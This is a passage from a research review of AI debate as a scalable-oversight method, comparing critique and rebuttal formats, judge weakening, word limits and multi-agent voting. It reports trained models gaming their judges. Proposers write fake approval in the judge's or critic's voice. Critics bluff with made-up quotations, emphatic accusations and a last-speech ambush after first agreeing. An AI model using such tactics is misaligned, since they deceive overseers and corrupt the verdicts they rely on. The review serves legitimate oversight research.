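One level of follow-up more than doubled coverage. A second level added only 1.3 points and nearly halved precision, because the critics split specific concerns into narrow or overlapping ones, so the system stops after one level. The fall in precision probably overstates the loss in quality, since some of these narrow concerns may be valid but too specific to match the reference list. When the researchers examined 100 unmatched concerns from the one-level version, they judged 40 to be real weaknesses described in more detail than on the list, and only 13 to be factually wrong.

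These levels differ from turns in a debate because each follow-up is a new critique with its own exchange, and every concern gets an answer and a revision even with no follow-ups. The results therefore show the value of asking for more specific critiques, but not how well the system would work if nobody answered for the paper.

An answer can lead a critic to state its complaint more exactly, even without refuting it. In one recorded exchange, the critic complained that a paper on generating sound claimed "broad applicability" after testing only a few instruments and singing. The model answering for the paper said that wider use was a future direction and that the experiments covered only audio. The critic then narrowed its complaint, saying that even within audio, the paper had tested only single instruments or voices, one note at a time.

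## Do extra turns matter more when debate is used for training?

Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and saw hardly any change in the verdicts, but their models weren't learning from those verdicts. In training, models change their arguments as they learn to exploit the judge's errors, so a turn that made no difference at the start may later stop an exploit from becoming more common.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one critique in 1,000 contains a made-up quotation from the answer. The judge always believes these critiques, while other critiques succeed 40% of the time. At each stage of training, every kind of critique becomes more common in proportion to how often it wins. After ten stages, nine critiques in ten contain a made-up quotation, and the judge rejects about 95% of all answers, right or wrong. Now suppose the proposer can reply, and its replies cut the success rate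 of made-up quotations to 30%, so they die out. Yet if an experimenter had removed the rebuttals before training, made-up quotations would have changed at most one more verdict in 1,000.

Models can also learn ways of fooling the judge that work on new questions. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of their usual data, the models' success at convincing a judge carried over to new questions better than their success at answering correctly. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each question.

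Kenton and colleagues use only Alice's first speech after training, so they accept that Bob may lie as long as his objections push her towards better answers.

### Answer, critique and rebuttal

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported training models on debates with one, two and three turns. A model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice and Bob, under different instructions. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. The tasks were competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that level but soon rose above it.

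The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress, except in a comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for being right.

| Source of Alice's reward | Alice's peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the answer | 72.6% |
| Judge who sees the answer and one critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

The critique recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which is only about two percentage points. But comparing peak accuracy makes the answer-only method look better than it is. Under that method, Alice's accuracy fell after its peak while her reward kept rising. With a critic, her accuracy levelled off and stayed high. A developer without the right answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

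Some of the delay in judge hacking may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debates to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's answers. But Alice seems to have stopped improving about 40% of the way through training, and Bob after about 25%. Alice's accuracy held up after that, so slower training probably isn't the whole explanation.

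Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who was absent. She did this in about 90% of her answers by the 30% mark of training, and in almost all of them by the 60% mark. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

One of these answers concerns a secretary who always types the top letter on a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed the eighth. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice said 128, but the right answer is 704, because the ninth letter may arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary may have typed it already. The judge accepted Alice's solution, much of which consists of imagined approval, such as "Bob can't find flaws".

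With a critic present, Alice didn't develop these habits, but Bob's behavior changed. Early in training he often conceded that Alice was right, but later he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he earned whatever Alice lost. In the debates of Elasky and colleagues, rebuttals had so little to correct partly because the critics could agree with the proposer and usually did. Training removes that reason, since it also rewards a critic for objecting to right answers if the judge believes the objection.

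### When the rebuttal helped

In preliminary experiments with the standard judge, Kenton and colleagues still found no advantage in adding a rebuttal as a third turn. They say this is because one critique was already enough to keep the judge's performance stable.

One of their debates suggests how the judge managed without a rebuttal. Alice had to find every *x* for which three expressions form a geometric sequence, and she correctly answered 64 and 1/4. Bob objected that she had applied a condition inconsistently when one term was zero. The judge worked through the algebra, checked that case and rejected the objection, making the same points that a rebuttal from Alice would have made.

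Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge. They stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. They measured its performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts have no relation to the truth. With the weakened judge, three turns kept verdicts more reliable than two, and two more reliable than one. Alice's accuracy also rose with the number of turns. With a rebuttal, the weakened judge trained Alice almost as well as the standard judge did with a single critique.

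The weakened judge was still worse than the standard judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. But with three turns, its performance declined about as fast as the standard judge's did with two. Kenton and colleagues suggest that how fast the judge's performance declines may matter more for Alice's accuracy than how well the judge performs, although a lower level of performance slows her learning.

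In two-turn debates, Bob exploited the weakened judge mostly by bluffing. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and he put his accusations in bold or capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. A rebuttal should be able to answer these objections, since Alice can point to what she actually wrote.

Alice also learned to use bold text, capital letters and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's opening answers improved, so Kenton and colleagues call the result a tentative point in favour of extra turns.

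The one three-turn debate they print doesn't show much of this. Bob asked the judge to look closely at Alice's calculus but didn't name an error, and Alice replied that her derivative was standard and correct. The judge sided with her but might have done so without the rebuttal, because Bob hadn't made a specific objection.

The benefit for a weak judge may be compatible with Khan and colleagues' finding that GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate in longer debates, because the setups differed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was a weaker model that couldn't see the story, and the debaters weren't training against it. The weakened judge at DeepMind could read the whole problem and solution but had no room to work through them. A rebuttal can do some of that work for the judge, but this helps less if the judge loses track of the exchange or can't check either side's claims.

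### Word limits as another defence

All these results depend on limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and rebuttals. Debaters lost reward in proportion to how far they exceeded the limit. Alice's opening solution and the model's private reasoning could be any length.

Without limits, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Khan and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in their model judges, which preferred longer arguments even when these were of lower quality and less persuasive. This made it hard for them to tell whether a change to the debate had helped or had just led to longer speeches.

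With two turns and the standard judge, all three word limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

A word limit can also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only Bob, using the right answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, he improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge was too hard to persuade. They didn't test whether a second speech would have helped him persuade it.

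The rules made the judge's job harder in another way. Alice wins if her final answer is right, even if her reasoning is wrong, so a judge who agrees with Bob about a bad step may still have to solve the problem to check her answer. In cross-examination, one bad step settles the debate against her.

### Selecting answers instead of training a model

Because training runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment imitated training with best-of-*n* selection. In its simplest form, a model writes *n* answers, and the researchers keep the one the judge scores highest. As *n* grows, the selected answer's score rises, much as a model's scores would during training. If the selected answer also becomes less likely to be right, the selection is exploiting the judge's mistakes.

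To include critics and rebuttals, the group built a tree of possible debates for each question:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. A weaker model read each exchange and gave the probability that the solution was correct.
3. The researchers averaged these probabilities to give each solution a score. To imitate a better critic, they gave more weight to the critiques that lowered the score most, and they did the reverse for rebuttals.
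4. They calculated how often the highest-scoring solution in a random draw of up to 20 would be right.

Each question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500, which partly explains why the main experiment has only 28 questions. They come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems; ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of the kind of grid puzzles Elasky and colleagues used; and miniF2F-Lean, a set of mathematical statements to prove in Lean. The group chose questions that Sonnet solved in some attempts but no more than 60%.

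| Questions | Selection with the answer only | Effect of adding a critique | Effect of then adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Accuracy fell | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Accuracy rose by about 20 points | Accuracy rose | Accuracy rose further |
| miniF2F-Lean | Signs of judge hacking | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell |

Longer debates use more computation, which could have explained the gains. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many tokens, or pieces of text, as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. The extra thinking improved accuracy on all three kinds of question. It helped more than debate on the Lean proofs, but less on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1. The gains from critiques and rebuttals on LiveCodeBench remained when the judge could reason before deciding.

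Rebuttals have a larger role in these debates than in those of Elasky and colleagues, because Arcadia Alignment forbade the critic to concede. Even a perfect program therefore received an objection. The proposer couldn't concede either. For code, it was instructed to trace the program on any input the critic named and show the actual output, which the judge can follow.

Lean proofs may be harder to defend in this way. A critic might say that a theorem the proof relies on doesn't exist in Lean's library, and the proposer might insist that it does. The judge can't look it up, so it has to rely on memory or believe one of them. With a rebuttal, the proposer won more often but its selected proofs were correct less often, as we would expect if the defence was persuasive whether or not the proof worked. A developer can run Lean to check a proof, but the same problem could arise in subjects with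 no such check.

### Does the critic have to learn?

Choosing stronger critiques or rebuttals made no measurable difference to overall accuracy, though small effects would have been hard to detect. A critic that followed its instructions did about as well as one selected for winning. But on five of the ten LiveCodeBench questions, stronger critiques helped because they were more likely to contain a counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find a counterexample, and selecting for strength lowered accuracy.

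One of the successful critiques was only partly right. The program had to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a tree, and its formula gave 6 for a centre with two neighbours. A weak critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula happened to be right in this case. With that critique, the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The true average is 5, because it takes one step from the centre to the first neighbour, then four on average to reach the other. The judge was right to reject the formula, but selection rewarded a miscalculated counterexample just as it would have rewarded a correct one.

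A follow-up analysis found that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking out the most damaging critiques made very little difference, except on LiveCodeBench when there was also a rebuttal. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge scored each solution with only one critique at a time, so its reaction to an unlucky choice of words could affect the reward more.

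Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train both sides together. In their preliminary experiments, training with Bob did no better than training without him when he didn't learn or when the debate could end in a draw. The two findings may be compatible. Arcadia Alignment picked the best of at most 20 solutions, while a long training run gives Alice far more opportunities to learn what a fixed critic misses. Best-of-*n* selection also treats each question separately, so it can't show whether she learns a trick that works on all of them.

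### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

Kenton and colleagues also discuss a concurrent training experiment by another team, which compared two-turn and four-turn debates, with the critic speaking last in both. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition mathematics problems, and the judge was either the same model or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

With the weaker judge, both debate formats produced a better proposer than training with a judge who heard no critic, but a worse one than training with the right answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods gave similar results, probably because that judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start. The team ran each format only once, and spent more effort improving the instructions for debate than for the comparison without a critic.

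The critics learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the four-turn format, they also learned to save their criticism for the extra speech, when the proposer could no longer respond. The critic would first say that the solution appeared correct, wait for the proposer's reply, and then declare in its final speech that the solution was wrong.

After about 50 steps of training, the weak judge in the four-turn format began to reject many more correct solutions, and its accuracy fell sharply. The stronger judge declined in the same way, but more slowly and less severely.

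The proposer's accuracy nevertheless kept rising. A harsh judge can still train a proposer if it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Here, the proposer attempted each question eight times per training step, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight, so harshness towards all eight did little to harm training.

Kenton and colleagues saw a similar result when they instructed Bob to mislead the weakened judge. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice reached about the same peak accuracy as with an ordinary Bob. A debate with bad final verdicts can still train a good proposer, but those verdicts are a problem for a developer who wants to use the judge after training.

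The two teams' results are hard to compare directly. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model already solved most of the problems it was given before training, and that the other team had weakened it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Speeches had the same limit, roughly 570 words, which is nearly four times the longest critique the DeepMind team allowed. So the attacks in the last speech may have worked partly because they were long.

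### Was it the length or the last word?

| Turns | Who speaks last | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | The proposer learned to exploit the judge |
| 2 | Critic | The critic bluffed, and without word limits it won almost every debate |
| 3 | Proposer | A weakened judge stayed more reliable than with two turns |
| 4 | Critic | The critic agreed first and attacked in its last speech |

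The rebuttal in the DeepMind experiment also gave Alice the last word, and that alone could explain why the weakened judge did better. If Bob was winning by bluffing, a speech from Alice after his might have reduced his advantage even if it didn't answer him.

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5, as a judge, favoured whoever spoke last. Human judges may favour whoever speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), they were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. In the debates where the experimenters hadn't tried to exploit a cognitive bias, the figures were 75% and 32%, though from only 72 observations. If human judges react this way to a proposer and a critic, they would favour the proposer in every format, because the proposer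 always speaks first.

However, the last speaker has also seen everything the opponent said and can make a claim that no one will challenge. Asking a judge to ignore the order of speeches doesn't remove these advantages.

The DeepMind comparison has two smaller complications. In three-turn debates, the judge had instructions to ignore who spoke last and to examine Alice's reply critically, while the two-turn instructions had no equivalent about speaking order. Bob also got less practice at fooling the judge in three-turn debates over the same number of training steps. Each training example taught one randomly chosen turn, which was Bob's critique half the time in two-turn debates but only a third of the time in three-turn debates.

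An experiment could separate these explanations by training a new pair of debaters in each of five formats:

| Format | Turns | Who speaks last | Does the last speech answer the previous one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, critique | 2 | Critic | Yes |
| Answer, critique, another critique | 3 | Critic | No |
| Answer, critique, closing statement by a proposer who hasn't seen the critique | 3 | Proposer | No |
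| Answer, critique, rebuttal | 3 | Proposer | Yes |
| Answer, critique, rebuttal, counter-rebuttal | 4 | Critic | Yes |

In the second format, two copies of the critic would each write a critique without seeing the other's. Comparing that format with a single critique would show what an extra speech does when the critic still speaks last. Replacing the second critique with a closing statement would show the effect of letting the proposer speak last. If a rebuttal then did better than the closing statement, it would have to be because the proposer had read the critique and could answer it. The four-turn format would show whether the benefit remains when the critic can respond.

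A fair comparison would need to give every later speech the same word limit, every role the same amount of practice, and the judge the same instructions. It would also need several runs of each format, both with and without a weakened judge. The main result would be the accuracy of the proposer's opening answers throughout training, because a format that only delays judge hacking might look best if training stopped early.

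### Why perfect play gives no warning

The theory of perfect play doesn't predict harm from extra turns, because it allows a different judge for each length of debate, and the judge of a longer debate can ignore the last speech. In training, the judge stays fixed while the debaters adapt to it. It reads every speech and can't simply ignore one that exploits its errors.

The theory also assumes that the honest side can always convince the judge, which isn't guaranteed when the judge is a language model. Suppose each bluff has a 1% chance of fooling the judge about a given answer, independently of the others. A critic that can search through 100 bluffs has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and with 500 the chance is over 99%. Training carries out this kind of search, and every extra speech adds more possible bluffs to try.

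If both sides become good enough at this search, whoever speaks last wins. Whether the answer is right or wrong, the critic wins after two turns, the proposer after three and the critic again after four, so v(2) = 0, v(3) = 1 and v(4) = 0. The judge's verdict then depends only on the number of turns, so the proposer can't learn anything from it.

A rebuttal can prevent this if a true reply is more convincing than another bluff. If Bob makes up a quotation, Alice can show the judge the real line, but her honest reply has no such advantage when the judge can't check the disputed claim. The DeepMind team and the team behind the four-turn debates both trained their models on mathematics, where the judge can check at least some of the claims. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasion on questions of value or taste. Rebuttals might be less useful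 there, even though the critic would have just as much reason to bluff.

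## Why do more rounds of group discussion between models often add little?

Many papers use "debate" for a procedure in which the models usually have no assigned sides and none has to win. Several models answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own, often for several rounds, with each model getting one chance to revise per round. A vote among the final answers or a moderator model then decides the result. The aim is a better answer from the group, whereas the judged debates on code and logic puzzles were meant to improve a weaker judge's verdicts.

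The models could also skip the discussion and vote on their first answers. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared the two methods with five copies of one small model on seven question sets, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives the average accuracy when every copy could read all the others' answers.

| Model | One copy alone | Vote without discussion | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 5 rounds |
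|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Much of Qwen's loss came from arithmetic problems, where the vote got 99% right, compared with 76% after two rounds of discussion and 67% after five. On the other six sets, two rounds did as well as the vote (73.4% against 73.2%), but accuracy fell to 71.1% after five. For Llama, the vote stayed ahead even when arithmetic was excluded. With a larger Qwen model, tested on two of the sets, the vote and the discussion were within a percentage point of each other.

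### Why revision can leave beliefs where they were

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a simple model of belief. Each copy assigns points to every possible answer, and the probability that it gives a particular answer equals that answer's share of the points. After reading the group's answers, including its own, it adds one point to an answer for each copy that gave it.

Suppose five copies of a model each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. After one round, each copy has ten points.

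| Right answers in the group | Chance of this | Each copy's new belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% |
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% |

The new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, because the rise in everyone's belief after a lucky first round balances the fall after an unlucky one. In every later round, too, the expected next belief equals the current one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

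A majority vote on the five copies' first answers is right 68.3% of the time, which is more often than a single copy is. If the copies vote after one round of discussion instead, the majority is right 66.7% of the time, because they have all added the same five answers to their tallies and are more likely to be wrong together.

The theorem requires that the answers a copy reads come from models whose average belief matches its own, as with identical copies. Its most important assumption is that models count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so a right answer with a clear proof earns one point, the same as a wrong guess. The theorem therefore assumes, but doesn't prove, that right answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones. If right answers earned two points each, a first round with three right answers would raise belief in the right answer from 60% to 69%. In the experiments, the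 average accuracy of the individual copies stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make discussion favour correct answers. Under one rule, a copy that gave the right answer could never change it, which raised Qwen's accuracy on formal logic after five rounds from 50% to 68%. The rule works only if someone already knows the right answers, and part of the gain comes from repeated guessing, because any copy that guessed correctly kept its answer. Two practical rules that favoured the majority's answer instead raised the five-round average across all seven sets from about 71% to 75% and 76%, still slightly below the vote without discussion.

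### What a group loses by agreeing

Discussion aimed at consensus may also drop useful evidence. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) model this in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* by assuming that such a discussion keeps only the points both models accept. They prove that an ideal judge never does better with this shortened record than with the full one, and does worse if the missing points would sometimes have reversed the decision.

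Suppose a judge starts at even odds on whether a solution contains a mistake. Both models agree that the arithmetic is right, which halves the odds of a mistake. One model also notices that the answer is in feet although the question asked for metres, which multiplies the odds by ten. With both points, the odds of a mistake are five to one, a probability of 83%, and the judge rejects the solution. If the models leave out the point about units because they didn't agree on it, the probability is 33%, and the judge accepts the solution.

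The proof relies on an ideal judge, who can ignore anything useless. A real judge might do better with a shorter record. In a good discussion, the second model would check the units and agree, so the point would not be lost.

Chen and colleagues also prove that competition between opposing sides doesn't guarantee improvement, because both sides may make arguments unconnected to the truth. The proof assumes cheap talk, where either side can make false claims without penalty. But a critic who has found an input on which a program fails has a strong incentive to show it to a judge who can run the program. Chen and colleagues' theoretical ranking puts truth-seeking collaboration first, consensus second and competition last, but it compares the best possible outcome of the first two with the worst possible outcome of competition.

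Chen and colleagues' experiments are better evidence. Pairs of different models looked for mistakes in GPT-4's answers, and one model in each pair also served as the judge. In collaboration, the models supplied evidence the other had missed and accepted each other's correct points. Results were scored from 0 to 100, on a scale that penalises missed mistakes more than false alarms. Over ten runs with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, collaboration scored 83.5, consensus 82.1 and competition 62.1, while GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. More rounds made little difference to collaboration but made competition worse. The choice of judge accounted for part of competition's low score, which rose to 71.0 when Llama judged instead of GPT-4o-mini.

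*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) records a conversation in which a group lost the right answer. The question was which measurement engineers use to choose the standard dimensions of a key, the small metal piece that locks a wheel to its shaft. Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering alone, correctly chose the diameter of the shaft. In the group, it spoke after two copies of the weaker Flash-Lite, which had both chosen the thickness of the key. It adopted their answer at once without mentioning its own, and all three were still wrong at the end. When Xu and colleagues told it to challenge the others and resist changing its answer, it defended the shaft diameter, and both copies of Flash-Lite switched to that answer in the second round.

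### What happened in longer discussions

Xu and colleagues chose four rounds for their main experiment after a pilot with 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. Each team had two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model, speaking in turn, and the ten combinations were drawn from seven models. Most of the gain in accuracy came by the fourth round. Agreement within the teams levelled off at about the same time, so later rounds may have added little because the models had stopped disagreeing. Fifty questions are too few to show that four is the right number, even for this task.

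The main experiment used 798 questions from four sets. On average, teams were right 68.8% of the time when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. The effect of who spoke first was still present after twelve speeches.

A single exchange can help a lot when the models differ. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) tested all 21 pairs of seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Aya 23. The models read 2,600 short stories and decided whether someone's behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each model answered, commented once on the other's answer and then decided again. The share of cases in which both were right rose from 29.5% to 63.7%. If they still disagreed, the larger Gemma 2 27B decided, which brought the final accuracy to 76.3%. But Gemma 2 27B alone was right 79.2%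 of the time, so on average the discussion didn't beat asking it directly.

Discussion does not always help, even on questions that take several steps. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, tested 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from two, three or four places. Two copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, and a moderator gave the answer. Compared with a vote among three separate answers, discussion raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 40.3% to 43.7% and lowered that of Ministral 3 8B from 49.0% to 47.0%.

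Llama's gain didn't grow steadily with the number of steps. It was largest on the three-step questions, at 13 points, or about 12 of the 90 questions. Over all 300 questions, Llama gained only ten correct answers, so it must have lost about two on the two-step and four-step questions combined. A step in MuSiQue is a fact to look up, not a reply that a judge needs to hear. Every discussion also had three rounds, so the results can't show whether questions with more steps need more rounds.

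Disagreement in the vote was a better guide to when discussion would help. On the 74 questions where Llama's three votes were all different, discussion corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled two right ones. On the other 226, it corrected 31 and spoiled 35. The pattern was weaker for Ministral, where discussion corrected 14 and spoiled nine when all votes differed, and corrected 13 and spoiled 24 otherwise. These gains may come partly from extra computation, because a typical discussion produced several times as much text as a vote.

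The sharpest drop after an added round comes from essay scoring, in a format closer to judged debate. In Keramati, Zhou and colleagues' *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate praises a school essay, a skeptic criticises it, and a judge scores it for one quality, such as organisation. The paper used two collections, of 1,569 and 723 essays, and measured agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. With a second round, agreement on organisation fell from 0.64 to 0.24 in one collection and from 0.47 to 0.20 in the other. Eight of the ten agreement scores fell, though one by only 0.01, and the other two rose slightly.

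Keramati and colleagues suggest that longer exchanges become wordy and drift away from the essay. The roles may also have contributed to the drops. The advocate could not mention weaknesses and the skeptic could not mention strengths, so neither could use a second speech to concede a point. The one-round scores almost match those reported for GPT-4o-mini, which was probably the model used. Each format had only one run, but chance alone is unlikely to explain drops this large.

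### Letting the debaters change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested cooperative discussion with two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, as judges. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative condition, the models looked for the premise or step on which their disagreement depended, and after each exchange they could keep their answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ended when they agreed, or after five turns.

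| Advisers | Better adviser alone | Judge hears two separate cases | Judge hears debate | Judge hears cooperative discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Cooperation clearly beat debate, which did no better than choosing between the two answers at random. But with the first pair, the judge did best after reading two separate cases, with no interaction. Always following the better adviser would also have beaten cooperation on average, although a supervisor may not know which adviser is better.

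The judge had little influence on the cooperative results. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted 605 of their 607 joint answers, so it almost never corrected them when they agreed on a wrong answer. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, the first pair's cooperation led to the right answer 38% of the time, compared with 57% for two separate cases. Stronger judges did about three points better with debate than with cooperation, perhaps because they could use the conflict.

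Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. A supervisor who could rely on that would have much less need for debate. A dishonest adviser arguing for the wrong answer could refuse to change its position, or talk its partner out of the right one.

### What applies to debate before a judge

The argument about unchanging beliefs mostly doesn't apply to judged debate, because only the judge has to change their mind, and the judge can check claims. For example, a debater can point to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can see it fail. Tallying answers doesn't include a check like this. The argument becomes relevant again when the judge can't check either side and decides by how many speakers agree or how sure they seem.

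The comparison with a vote also applies to debate. A longer debate gives the models more chances to notice something, but so do several critiques written separately. To test whether replies help, an experimenter should therefore give both methods the same amount of computation, as Wen and colleagues did when they compared an extra level of criticism with a vote among critiques.

The danger of early agreement also applies to a critic, at least when it is free to agree with the proposer. A critic that reads a confident solution before forming its own view may drop a sound objection, as Gemini did with the shaft. If the critic solved the problem first and the judge saw both its first and final answers, the judge could see such a change. Forbidding the critic to agree would also preserve the objection, but it would produce more false ones.
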